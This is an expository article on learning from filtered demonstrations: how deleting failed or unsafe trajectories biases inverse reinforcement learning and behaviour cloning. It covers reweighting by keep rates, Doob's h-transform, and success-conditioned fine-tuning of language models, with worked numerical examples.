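# Inferring an agent's policy from demonstrations that have been filtered

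## Demonstrations, noisily rational agents and filters

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers how an agent chooses its actions, or what the agent is trying to achieve, from a record of its behaviour. The agent may be a person, a robot or another program. Most methods treat the record as a fair sample of the agent's behaviour, but often someone has deleted failed attempts, removed unsafe runs or stopped the recording early. A program that ignores this filtering can wrongly conclude that the agent is more skilful or more cautious than it is, or that it has different aims.

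### States, actions and trajectories

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) tried to learn what taxi drivers care about in a route. They collected GPS traces from 25 drivers around Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described the road network as a Markov decision process, the standard model of a sequence of choices. The state s is the road segment the taxi is on, one of over 300,000. An action a is a move from one segment to the next at an intersection. The transition probability T(s′|s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. On a road map every move has one certain result, though a bridge that is sometimes closed would make the result of a move uncertain. The reward is a number that measures how much the agent likes a state or an action. For the drivers it is negative and reflects a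 trade-off between time, safety, stress and fuel.

A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run, here one trip. Its return R(τ) is the sum of its rewards, and in many models a discount factor reduces later rewards. The driver's policy π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. A demonstration is a trajectory that the learner sees in whole or in part.

With μ(s₀) for the probability of starting in state s₀, the probability of a trajectory is a product:

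P(τ) = μ(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × T(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × T(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

Suppose a driver heads for the bridge with probability 0.7, the bridge is open with probability 0.9, and on the far side the driver takes the riverside road with probability 0.6. From that starting point, the route has probability 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.38. The 0.9 depends on the city, while the other two numbers depend on the driver. When a learner compares two candidate policies on complete data, the city's factors are the same for both and cancel. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses a deterministic environment, so the probability of a trajectory is the product of its action probabilities. With filtered data, the city's factors may not cancel, because whether a trip is recorded can depend on whether the bridge was open.

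### Two models of a noisily rational agent

A noisily rational agent takes better actions more often than worse ones, like a driver who often, but not always, takes the best route. Researchers model this behavior in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both use the exponential function.

The step-wise softmax model looks at one decision at a time. Each action has a value Q(s, a), the expected return from taking it now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent's policy is then

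π(a|s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this Boltzmann rationality. Such an agent takes every action with some probability, and high-value actions with more.

The maximum entropy model assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. In a world without chance it reads

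P(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(β R(τ′)) over all possible trajectories τ′. Ziebart and colleagues arrived at this form by asking for the distribution over routes that matches the drivers' average use of each kind of road and turn, and is otherwise as spread out as possible.

Ziebart and colleagues use a small example to show how the two models differ. Three routes with the same reward lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. In the step-wise model, the driver first chooses between two equally good roads and then, on the shared stretch, between two more, so the separate route gets 50% and the others 25% each. Drivers are indifferent between the routes in both models, but two thirds of them turn onto the shared stretch in the first model and half in the second. A learner that assumed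 the wrong model would mistake this difference for a preference.

Which model fits people better is partly an empirical question. On held-out taxi trips, the most likely route under the maximum entropy model overlapped with the real one for 78.8% of the distance on average, against 77.3% for the step-wise model. The gap is statistically significant but small, and it comes from one kind of task. The most roundabout trips were also removed before the comparison, so it provides little evidence about which model would have handled them better.

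Randomness in the environment complicates the maximum entropy model. Ziebart and colleagues multiplied exp(R(τ)) by the transition probabilities along the trajectory, as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) later derived the same formula without the approximation, as the distribution closest to the environment's dynamics that matches the demonstrated averages. But suppose an agent has only one possible action, and a fair coin toss decides whether its reward is 1 or 0. With β at 1, the formula gives the reward of 1 a probability of 0.73, as if the agent could influence the coin. A variant called maximum causal entropy avoids this because it leaves the transition probabilities unchanged and maximises the entropy of the agent's choices only. Its policy is again a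 softmax at each step, but over a "soft" value that includes a bonus for the number of good continuations an action leaves open. In the three-route example, this bonus restores the two-thirds share for the shared stretch.

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours what is better. It runs from uniformly random choice at zero to optimal choice at infinity, as Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, sets out. Take one decision between two routes, with nothing to decide afterwards, where one is worth 1 unit more than the other. Here the two models agree, and the better route gets:

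| β | Probability of the better route |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 95% |

Only the product of β and the reward enters the formulas, so a careless driver with strong preferences and a careful driver with weak ones can look identical. Ho and colleagues instead use λ = 1/β, so a larger λ means more noise.

Neither model accounts for habit. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who has walked to work by route A four days in a row although route B is better. If the reward is fixed, the maximum entropy model still gives B a high probability on day five, because it treats each trip as an independent draw. Laidlaw and Dragan instead put the exponential weights on whole policies, so that past choices help predict later ones. This matters for filtered records because the simplest calculations also assume independent draws.

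### What the learner wants to know

Behaviour cloning uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a function from the recorded states to the agent's actions. One early success, according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), was ALVINN, a 1988 system whose small neural network turned camera images into driving actions. The examples contain only the action the agent took. In an illustration from *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a driver has an 80% chance of turning right, but the learner receives only the label "turn right". It can estimate the 80% only by counting how often the driver turns right over many visits to similar junctions, and a filter can distort those counts.

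Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent pursues from its behaviour. The learner assumes a model of the agent, such as one of the two above, and favours candidate rewards under which the demonstrations would be probable. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, notes that many candidate rewards fit even complete data. The formal definition in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) assumes that the learner observes every demonstrated trajectory perfectly, and has no term for trajectories the learner never receives.

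Whether a learner needs the agent's policy or its reward depends on the use. Predicting an agent requires its policy. Ziebart and colleagues, for example, had as one aim to warn drivers of traffic trouble on the road they were about to take. The reward is more useful when conditions change. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose footstep planning carried over to new terrain because its makers had recovered a reward from the demonstrations instead of copying the steps. People also want the reward in order to find out what somebody prefers. Skalse and Abate point out that its accuracy is then crucial, whereas a reward used only to aid imitation need not be the true one. Somebody building a delivery robot may care only that the parcels arrive. A record with the failures removed could suit that person very well, but it would badly mislead an insurer who wanted to know how often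 the original drivers crashed.

### Kinds of filter

A filter is a rule or process that keeps each trajectory τ in the record with probability w(τ). Under a strict rule such as "delete every crash", w(τ) is always 0 or 1. If a reviewer tries to delete every crash but misses some, w(τ) for a crash is between 0 and 1. A trajectory's share of the record is proportional to P(τ) × w(τ), where P(τ) is its probability before filtering. The filter's effect on the observed actions depends on which features of a trajectory determine w.

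Whether a demonstration is kept may depend on chance alone, as when an engineer keeps a random tenth of a log to save storage, or on the starting state. Both cases occur in astronomy. KIPAC's lecture notes *Missing Information, Missing Data, and Selection Effects* discuss random selection and galaxy clusters that are missing because they lie outside the area a sky survey covers. With taxis, the equivalent of the second case would be trips that start beyond the edge of the map. Similarly, in robotics, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a method that retrieves old demonstrations according to how relevant their scene is to the new task.

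Filters on actions are common in data cleaning. Ziebart and colleagues discarded roughly 30% of their taxi trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. A trip of fewer than ten road segments may reflect the passenger's destination more than the driver's choices, and noise may come from the GPS receiver. But drivers do go in circles, and discarding cyclic trips removes the evidence of that behavior.

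A filter on the outcome keeps the trajectories that ended well. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) describes the practice of collecting trajectories, picking out the successes and training a policy to imitate only those. One version, rejection sampling with supervised fine-tuning, is a standard way to train language models on their own better answers. The learner's designers wrote this filter, so this is one of the few cases where anyone can inspect w.

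The hardest filters to handle depend on the agent's own goal. Ho and colleagues asked people to move to one of three possible goals on a small grid. Some only had to reach the goal, while others earned a bonus if a partner who watched their moves could then do well at the task. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people approached from the side that revealed which goal they were heading for. Those with a partner watching did so in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach the goal. These participants chose their path in advance and deleted nothing. But a demonstrator who records several takes and keeps the one that makes the goal clearest applies the same preference as a filter, and w then differs between goals even for the same path.

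Real filters mix these kinds, and some fit none of them. *Physical AI* describes a method, CUPID, that scores a demonstration by its estimated effect on the performance of the robot trained on it. Whether a trajectory stays in the dataset then depends on the learner as well as the agent.

### Truncation and censoring

It also matters whether the record shows that something is missing. Under truncation, whole trajectories are absent and the record has no trace of them. As KIPAC explains, a sky survey is truncated because clusters too faint to detect leave no entry, and the total number of clusters is unknown. A folder of successful robot runs with no log of the attempts is also truncated. Under censoring, the learner knows that a trajectory exists but cannot see part of it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of vehicles with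 an intermittent GPS signal, where the car clearly drove from one recorded point to the next but the route between them is missing. Knowing only how many trajectories were deleted is an intermediate case. The 30% figure for the taxi trips does not recover any of the deleted routes, but it does set the average keep probability at about 0.7.

### Three ways to treat a filtered record

A learner can imitate the filtered demonstrations directly to produce behaviour that meets the filter's standard, even if the agent usually behaved differently. It can instead try to infer the agent's underlying policy, or the reward behind it, by using the probability of the demonstrations given that they passed the filter. Or it can treat behaviour missing from the demonstrations as evidence of constraints on the agent, and try to recover those constraints. Work on this last approach, such as *Multi-Objective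 Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), often starts from the maximum entropy model. If no taxi in the record turns left at a certain junction, though turning left would have saved several minutes, the learner infers that a sign probably forbids it.

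## How removing trajectories changes the observed action probabilities

Suppose 250 travellers set out for a town across a river, and 200 choose a bridge while 50 choose a longer road. The bridge is often closed, so only 50 of the 200 reach the town, but everyone who takes the road arrives. A clerk at the town gate records the route of each traveller who arrives, so the clerk's book lists 50 who came by the bridge and 50 who came by the road. A learner with only this book would conclude that travellers have no preference, although 80% of them chose the bridge.

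The size of this error depends on how likely travellers on each route are to appear in the book. The probability is 0.25 for a traveller on the bridge and 1 for a traveller on the road. For a traveller who has not yet chosen, it is 100/250, or 0.4. Dividing each route's probability by 0.4 gives the factor by which filtering changes that route's share. The bridge's share is multiplied by 0.25/0.4 = 0.625, so it falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The road's share is multiplied by 1/0.4 = 2.5 and rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

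### The reweighting formula

The keep rate k(s) is the probability that a trajectory passes the filter, given that it has reached state s. Likewise, k(s, a) is the probability that it passes, given that the agent has reached s and taken action a there. The underlying policy π(a|s) is how the agent really chooses. The filtered policy, written π⁺(a|s), is how often action a follows state s among the trajectories that passed. Bayes' rule connects the two:

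π⁺(a|s) = P(a and passed | s) / P(passed | s) = π(a|s) × k(s, a) / k(s).

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability. The second writes the numerator as the probability that the agent takes a, times the probability that the trajectory then passes the filter. Since k(s) is the average of k(s, a) under the agent's policy, the new probabilities still sum to 1.

Russo derives this formula for a filter that keeps only successes, where the keep rates are chances of success. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, reached the same form for policies trained on trajectories labeled with their outcomes. The derivation doesn't require the filter to select for success, so it also applies to a reviewer who deletes embarrassing runs, and to reviewers who are inconsistent. Russo handles partly successful outcomes by attaching a weighted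 coin toss to each trajectory and counting heads as success. The same method turns any filter into a success filter if the coin lands heads with probability w(τ), the chance that the filter keeps trajectory τ.

The observed shares depend only on the ratios between keep rates. If the clerk loses half the pages of the book at random, all the keep rates halve and the observed shares stay the same, apart from sampling noise. No keep rate exceeds 1, so filtering can multiply an action's share by at most 1/k(s). The taxi researchers kept about 70% of their trips. At a junction where the keep rate was also 0.7, a turn's observed share could be at most 1.43 times its true share. Even a filter that removes only 1% of all trajectories can reduce a share to zero, because it can remove every instance of an action that the agent takes 1% of the time.

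### Working backwards from the end

A filter often judges a trajectory on something that happens long after the choice of interest. To find the keep rate at the earlier choice, start at the end and work backwards. At a final state, k is whatever the filter does with a trajectory that ends there: 1 if it always keeps such a trajectory, 0 if it always deletes it. For earlier points, alternate between two averages:

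k(s, a) = Σ T(s′|s, a) × k(s′), summing over the possible next states s′,

k(s) = Σ π(a|s) × k(s, a), summing over the actions a.

The first averages over what the environment may do next, and the second averages over what the agent may do. If a reviewer can also reject a trajectory because of a single action, k(s, a) is multiplied by the probability that the action passes review.

Suppose an agent first picks A or B, each with probability 0.5, and then takes a second action. A reviewer looks only at the second action, and keeps the run with probability 0.9 if it began with A and 0.3 if it began with B. Working backwards, k is 0.9 after A and 0.3 after B, so at the start it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The formula then gives A an observed share of 0.5 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.75. In a thousand runs, on average, 450 of the 500 that began with A are kept, but only 150 of the 500 that began with B.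 A is therefore three times as common as B in the kept runs, even though the agent had no preference between them and the reviewer never looked at that choice.

The recursion depends on both the agent's policy and the filter's rule. Suppose the reviewer deletes every run whose second action is reckless, and the agent is reckless 10% of the time after A and 70% of the time after B. This produces the keep rates above. If the agent were equally careful after A and B, the same rule would leave the first choice undistorted. To know how much a filter distorts an early choice, one must therefore know both what it deletes and how the agent behaves afterwards.

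### Doob's h-transform

The formula and its recursion are a case of a general result in probability theory called Doob's h-transform, after the mathematician Joseph Doob. It concerns Markov chains, which are random processes whose next step depends only on the current state. Let p(x, y) be the chance of moving from x to y, and let h(x) be the chance of eventually meeting some condition, starting from x. Among the runs that meet the condition, the chance of moving from x to y is

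p(x, y) × h(y) / h(x).

For a filtered agent, h is the keep rate. *Sampling rare trajectories using stochastic bridges* (Aguilar, Baron and colleagues, 2021) states that h must equal the average of its own value one step later. The backward recursion guarantees this. The paper also confirms that when h is the chance of finishing at a chosen point, the transformed probabilities are the ones we would observe among the runs that finished there.

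One of their simulations shows how misleading such a count can be. A walker on a line steps up with probability 0.45 and otherwise down, so it tends to drift down. None of the plotted ordinary runs, which start at 25, reached 70 within 500 steps. Runs selected to finish at 70, 130 or 150 climb to their end point, and someone who saw only those runs would conclude that the walker is more likely to step up than down.

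Physicists use the transform to avoid having to generate runs and throw most of them away. *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning* (Coghi and Garrahan, 2025) describes that method, in which each run is kept or discarded according to where it ended. The transformed process gives the same collection of runs with nothing discarded. A learner therefore cannot distinguish a filtered record, from the record alone, from the complete record of some other agent, possibly in some other environment.

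### When the filtered agent seems to have a clock or a memory

The agents considered so far choose actions based only on the current state. Whether the filtered record preserves that property depends on what information the filter uses. The simplest case is the clerk's book, which lists every traveller who arrives, no matter when. *Strong transience for one-dimensional Markov chains with asymptotically zero drifts*, a 2022 paper on chains of this kind, treats the same condition in general, for a chain that must reach a given state at some point. The function h is then the probability of ever reaching that state. Neither h nor the new step probabilities depend on time.

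When trajectories are selected by their state at a deadline, the observed action probabilities can vary with time even if the policy does not. Tóth (2025) notes in *Lonely passenger problem* that a Markov chain selected on its last state is still a Markov chain, but its probabilities generally vary with time even if the original ones did not. His paper is about passengers who board buses at random. Suppose there are two buses and three passengers, and we keep only the runs in which neither bus leaves empty. Without selection, the second passenger boards the empty bus with probability 1/2, and so does the third if it is still empty. In the selected runs, these probabilities are 2/3 and 1. The passengers appear to grow more concerned about the empty bus as departure approaches, although each chose at random. Similarly, a record of drivers who arrived before nine o'clock may show them driving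 more urgently at ten to nine than at eight, even if their habits never change with the hour. A learner that doesn't account for the time will average the two behaviors.

Filtering trajectories by their past actions can make a policy appear to depend on those actions when it doesn't. Suppose a driver passes the same junction twice, independently taking a detour each time with probability 1/2, and an editor deletes trips with two detours. Three equally likely kinds of trip survive: a detour the first time only, the second time only, or neither time. In the surviving trips, the driver never takes a detour on the second pass after taking one on the first, but does so half the time otherwise. An observer might well conclude that the driver limits each trip to one detour, although the driver has no such rule.

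The reweighting formula holds again if the state includes the past information that the filter depends on, which in this example is whether the driver has already made a detour. For filters that depend on how much time a run has spent in each state, Coghi and Garrahan prove that the selected process is not Markov in the original states but becomes Markov once those times are added to the state. Often a smaller addition is enough. *Markov chains conditioned never to wait too long at the origin* (2009) selects runs that never stay in one particular state beyond a time limit, and it adds only the length of the current wait. Very long runs may need no addition. In *Nonequilibrium Markov processes conditioned on large deviations* (2014), Chetrite and Touchette show that selecting on a quantity accumulated over a whole run gives a process that, as the run gets longer, behaves like an ordinary Markov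 chain in the original states.

Filtering can also shift the action probabilities in a record that pools several agents, because it changes the share of runs that come from each. Suppose there are equal numbers of experts and novices, and the filter keeps 90% of the experts' runs and 30% of the novices'. As in the A-or-B example, three quarters of the surviving runs are then the experts'. At a junction where experts always turn left and novices always turn right, left turns rise from half to three quarters, although neither group's policy has changed. Eysenbach and colleagues describe pooled data as an average of the separate policies, weighted by how often each one acts in a given state. They then reweight this average according to the outcome. But each run comes from a single type of agent, so earlier moves help predict the rest of the run. Russo therefore lets the state include the full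 history when the data come from a mixture of policies.

### The shift in log-odds

For an agent that follows the step-wise softmax model, with probabilities proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), the effect of a filter takes a very simple form. Divide the filtered probability of an action a by that of another action b. Both k(s) and the softmax's own denominator cancel. Taking logarithms leaves

log [π⁺(a|s) / π⁺(b|s)] = β × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] + log [k(s, a) / k(s, b)].

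The left-hand side is the observed log-odds, which is zero when the two actions are equally common. The first term on the right comes from the agent's policy and the second from the filter. A learner that assumes the data is complete sets the second term to zero, so its estimate of the agent's preferences includes the filter's effect.

| Choice | Agent's term | Filter's term | Observed log-odds | Observed share of the first option |
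|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge or road | 1.39 | −1.39 | 0 | 50% |
| A or B | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 75% |
| Better or worse route, β = 1, values 1 apart, better route kept twice as often | 1 | 0.69 | 1.69 | 84% |

In the first row, the filter hides the agent's preference. In the second, it makes an agent with no preference appear to have one. In the third, the agent does prefer the better route, and the filter exaggerates that preference.

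The learner's error depends on which quantity it is given. If it is given β and estimates values, its error is the filter's term divided by β. The filter's 1.10 in the second row becomes an error of 2.2 in the estimated value difference for an agent with β = 0.5, but 0.37 for one with β = 3. A given filter distorts the estimate more for noisier agents because their choices are weaker evidence of their values. If the learner is instead given the values and estimates β, it estimates β as 1.69 in the third row, when the true value is 1, and so overestimates how careful the driver is.

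Some filters make a demonstrator's data look exactly like that of a more rational demonstrator. Suppose a driver with β = 1 chooses between two routes whose values differ by 1, and takes the better one 73% of the time. An editor keeps all trips by the better route and 13.5% of the others. The better route then makes up 95% of the record, the same share as in the unfiltered record of a driver with β = 3. With more than two routes, the match is still exact if the editor's keep rate is proportional to exp(2Q), where Q is the route's value, because multiplying exp(Q) by exp(2Q) gives exp(3Q).

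Filtering causes the same shift in the maximum entropy model, which gives exponential weights to whole trajectories. In a deterministic environment, the observed log-odds of two trajectories are β times the difference in their returns plus the log ratio of their probabilities of passing the filter. Random faults can therefore look like a preference for shorter trajectories. Suppose a recorder fails with probability 1% at every step, and engineers discard the whole trip whenever it does. A 10-step trip survives with probability 0.90 and a 100-step trip with probability 0.37, so drivers who are indifferent between the two will seem to choose the short one 71% of the time. The fitted reward will include a penalty of about 0.01/β per step, as it would if drivers really had a slight dislike of long routes.

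### Luck in the record

When chance plays a part in the environment, the filter changes the observed transitions as well as the observed actions. The derivation is the same as before, applied to the environment's move instead of the agent's:

T⁺(s′|s, a) = T(s′|s, a) × k(s′) / k(s, a).

In reality, a quarter of the travellers who set out for the bridge get across. Everyone who crosses arrives, so the keep rate after crossing is 1, while the keep rate on setting out for the bridge is 0.25. The observed chance of getting across is therefore 0.25 × 1/0.25 = 1, and the bridge appears from the clerk's book never to have been closed.

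Together, the two formulas multiply a trajectory's probability by k(s, a)/k(s) at each action and by k(s′)/k(s, a) at each transition. The intermediate keep rates cancel in the product over the whole trajectory. For a successful bridge crossing, the action contributes a factor of 0.625 and the transition a factor of 4. Their product is 2.5, so successful crossings rise from 20% of all journeys to 50% of the recorded ones. If journeys have different starting points, filtering also multiplies each starting point's share by a factor proportional to its keep rate.

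A learner that estimates transitions from the same record makes a second mistake. It estimates that the bridge is always open, so the obvious explanation for half the travellers taking the long way round is that they dislike the bridge. A learner with independent knowledge of the bridge avoids this error, but it still has to account for the filter's term in the log-odds.

Copying the actions in filtered runs does not reproduce their results. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a gambling task in which an agent tries three actions equally often. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time, but its losses are so large that its average reward is −2.5. The third never gives exactly 1. If we keep only the runs with a reward of 1, two thirds of them used the safe action and one third used the gamble, which always wins in this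 record. An agent that copies these proportions averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, or about −0.17, whereas always choosing the safe action would give 1. More data of the same kind would not help, because Paster and colleagues note that the filtered runs have unrealistic dynamics and that no policy could generate them in the real environment.

Russo distinguishes the states visited in successful runs from the states visited by a policy that imitates the actions in those runs. The two can differ because successful runs also had lucky draws from the environment, which the imitator can't reproduce. In Russo's formula, visits to a state in successful runs equal its ordinary visits times k(s), divided by the overall success rate. Finding which states the imitator visits requires running it.

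In the bridge example, journeys in the clerk's book reach the far bank, the point just after the crossing, more often than journeys by someone who imitates the book. Of the original travellers, 20% reached the far bank, so the share in the book is 20% × 1/0.4 = 50%. The imitator takes the bridge half the time and gets across on a quarter of those attempts, and so reaches the far bank in 12.5% of journeys. In total the imitator arrives 62.5% of the time, which is more than the original travellers' 40% but far below the 100% in the book. Russo proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate. Russo also uses the largest ratio between the book's visit rate and the imitator's, here 50/12.5 = 4, to bound how much a slightly inaccurate copy can lose compared with an exact one.

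This problem disappears when the environment is deterministic. Each action leads to exactly one next state, so k(s′) equals k(s, a) and the recorded transitions are the true ones. Russo's example is text generation by a language model, where the state is the text so far and an action appends the next piece of text. Paster and colleagues prove a condition that also covers environments with chance. A policy trained with unlimited data on the runs that reached a given outcome will itself reach that outcome every time if and only if selecting on the outcome leaves the environment's responses to the agent's actions unchanged.

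### When filtering leaves the action probabilities unchanged

The filtered policy equals the underlying policy in a state s if k(s, a) is the same for every action that the agent might take there, because the ratio k(s, a)/k(s) is then 1. If k(s, a) is the same for only two of the actions, the filter still preserves their relative frequency. For example, if trips by the motorway and by the coast road are equally likely to survive, their relative frequency in the record is right even if the filter has removed every trip through the town centre.

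A random tenth of a log meets the condition because the keep rate is 0.1 everywhere. A filter on the starting state also meets it, provided that the agent chooses by the current state alone. Such a filter changes which journeys appear, and therefore how often each junction appears, but not what drivers do at a given junction. This can fail if the record pools several kinds of driver. For example, a filter that removes trips starting at the airport may remove mostly the drivers who know the motorway best. A filter on outcomes does not distort the observed action probabilities once the outcome is settled. Travellers who have crossed the bridge will arrive whatever they do next, so the clerk's book shows their behaviour on the far bank correctly.

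Filtering cannot change the observed action probabilities in a state where the agent always takes the same action. Russo covers this case with a measure called action-influence, the variance of the keep rates across the agent's choices divided by the square of their average. It is zero exactly when the filter leaves the policy in that state unchanged. Russo also shows that it equals the chi-squared divergence between the filtered and the underlying policy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For an agent that picks equally between two options with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, action-influence is 0.0001, and the options make up 49.5% and 50.5% of the successes. Action-influence is 0.25 in the A-or-B example and 0.56 for the bridge and the road.

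The amount of deleted data is a poor guide to how much the observed action probabilities change. The filter in the first of these cases discards half of all runs and barely changes them, while the A-or-B reviewer discards only 40% and makes an indifferent agent appear to have a three-to-one preference. Equal keep rates also preserve only the action probabilities. Suppose the travellers choose between two bridges, each open a quarter of the time. Arrivals correctly reflect their preference between the bridges, but the clerk's book shows both bridges as always open.

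## Imitating the filtered record as it stands

If the builder of a delivery robot cares only that parcels arrive, and the demonstrations were filtered for success, the filtered policy is the right one to learn. The filter has already selected the behaviour worth copying. Correcting for it would teach the robot the underlying policy, which is worse because it sometimes drops parcels.

The approach also requires only supervised learning on the surviving trajectories. The learner does not need a model of the demonstrator's rationality, an estimate of the demonstrator's reward or any knowledge of the keep rates. Russo writes that practitioners like success conditioning because it seems to avoid the elaborate procedures of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error using a reward for each attempt.

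### Language models trained on their own correct answers

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers sample several answers to each problem from a language model, check them, and train the model on the correct ones. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) traces the practice to STaR, a 2022 method in which Zelikman and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on its own successful reasoning. Yuan and colleagues described the general method in 2023. Russo cites the Llama models and DeepSeek-R1 as later examples.

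Recent projects often combine imitation of filtered demonstrations with reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which presents a model for agents that act in the physical world, places imitation between two rounds of reinforcement learning. The model from the first round makes four attempts at each question, and the attempts that pass an answer check are used to retrain an earlier version of the model for the second round. *CUA-Master* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer, repeatedly fine-tunes on all the verified trajectories collected so far, restarting from the same base model each time. It then uses reinforcement learning to get past a plateau.

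The gains from one round can be modest. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) had a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters attempt problems that it rarely solved. Training on its correct solutions raised its average score on five benchmarks from 40.26% to 42.11%. Injecting random embeddings into the model made its attempts more varied. With the same number of attempts, the share of hard problems with at least one correct solution rose from 23.75% to 49.68%, and training on those solutions gave an average score of 43.77%. A problem that the model never solves leaves nothing in the filtered record, so without such measures the filter steers training towards what the model can already do.

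Filtering can also narrow the range of solutions. *MusaCoder* (2026) describes a model that writes code for graphics processors, trained on data that excludes attempts that fail to compile, give inaccurate results, run unreliably or seem to cheat. According to the paper, a model trained on the remaining attempts may imitate a few common templates, leaving little variety for later reinforcement learning. The training method therefore starts from all the correct solutions instead of only the fastest, groups similar ones and uses 4 to 8 representatives per problem. This second filter deliberately departs from the filtered policy, so a template that made up 90% of the correct attempts, for example, no longer makes up 90% of the training data.

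### Why copying successes improves a policy

Russo proves that success conditioning solves a particular trust-region problem. A trust-region method uses data from an old policy to predict how well a new one would do. The prediction becomes less reliable as the two policies move apart, so the method limits the size of the change.

With a filter that keeps only successes, the keep rates k(s, a) and k(s) are chances of success, and their difference is the advantage of action a. For a new policy π′, the predicted gain is

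L(π′) = Σ d(s) × π′(a|s) × [k(s, a) − k(s)],

summing over states and actions, where d(s) is the average number of visits to s under the old policy π. The prediction ignores the fact that π′ may visit different states. To measure the size of the change in a state, Russo uses the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ [π′(a|s) − π(a|s)]² / π(a|s),

summing over actions.

For each action, the proof compares the proportional change in its probability, x = π′(a|s)/π(a|s) − 1, with its proportional advantage, y = k(s, a)/k(s) − 1. When we average over the states in successful trajectories, with actions drawn from π, the predicted gain is proportional to the average of xy, and the size of the change is the average of x². Russo limits this size to the average of y², the action-influence defined earlier.

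By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of xy is at most the square root of the product of the averages of x² and y². Under the limit, the average of xy therefore cannot exceed the average of y², and it reaches this maximum when x equals y for every action. The filtered policy meets this condition because filtering multiplies each action's probability by k(s, a)/k(s), so no other policy within the limit has a larger predicted gain.

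When x equals y, the averages of xy, x² and y² are equal. Russo shows that this holds at each state, so relative improvement, the size of the policy change and action-influence are all equal. Relative improvement is the proportional gain in the chance of success from using the filtered policy for one choice and the old policy afterwards. Using the filtered policy throughout gains at least as much.

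The identity is easy to check in the bridge example because there is only one choice. Imitating the clerk's book raises the arrival rate from 0.4 to 0.625, a relative improvement of 0.5625. The chi-squared change is (0.5 − 0.8)²/0.8 + (0.5 − 0.2)²/0.2 = 0.5625, and the action-influence is also 0.5625.

This result explains why exact copying is safe, but it does not show that the method changes the policy by the right amount. The limit is the action-influence in the data, which can be tiny. In Russo's example of two options with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, an agent that copies the successes succeeds with probability 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005, up from 0.5. Always choosing the second option would give 0.505, so the imitator closes 1% of the gap. Each round of perfect filtering and copying multiplies the odds of choosing the better option by only 1.02, so the agent would need about 230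 rounds to choose it 99% of the time.

The chi-squared limit especially restricts increases in the probability of rare actions, because π(a|s) is in the denominator. With a limit of 1, a new policy can raise the probability of an action taken once in 10,000 choices to about 1%. The same limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the old, which some other trust-region methods use, would allow about 16%. The chi-squared limit restricts dropping actions much less, so a policy can narrow more easily than it can widen. Russo notes that repeated success conditioning has no forced exploration and could stall if the policy collapses onto poor behaviour.

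Developers who have both policies can use the identity to estimate the improvement without any new attempts, by comparing the policies' action probabilities along successful trajectories. If the policies barely differ, there was little to gain from that record. Russo leaves open how well this test works in large-scale training.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Russo shows that if developers collect new trajectories after every small update, success conditioning updates the policy in the same direction as REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The two methods differ when developers make many updates on the same batch, because success conditioning then moves the policy towards a fixed target, the filtered version of the policy that produced the batch.

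This connection helps explain a result that Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) call surprising in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They trained language models to reason using only correct answers and got results competitive with those of GRPO and PPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. They think wrong answers can be useful too, but argue that developers should choose them more carefully.

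Even so, leaving out failures limits how far a policy can improve before developers have to collect new attempts. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that, without negative examples, training favors policies close to the one that produced the data. The plateau in *CUA-Master* is consistent with this explanation, though it could have other causes.

### Policies that take a target return as input

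Some learners keep the whole record and label it instead of deleting the failures. To train a return-conditioned policy, the learner labels each step of a trajectory with the total reward that followed, then trains a model to predict the action from the state and the label. To use the policy, someone sets a high target return and subtracts each reward from it as it is received. The policy imitates the trajectories that had the target return, so one model can represent many filtered policies, one for each return.

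The best-known example is Decision Transformer (Chen et al., 2021), which uses the same kind of neural network as language models. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a small conventional network given the same labels matches it on most of a standard set of simulated locomotion tasks. The labels therefore seem to matter more than the type of network.

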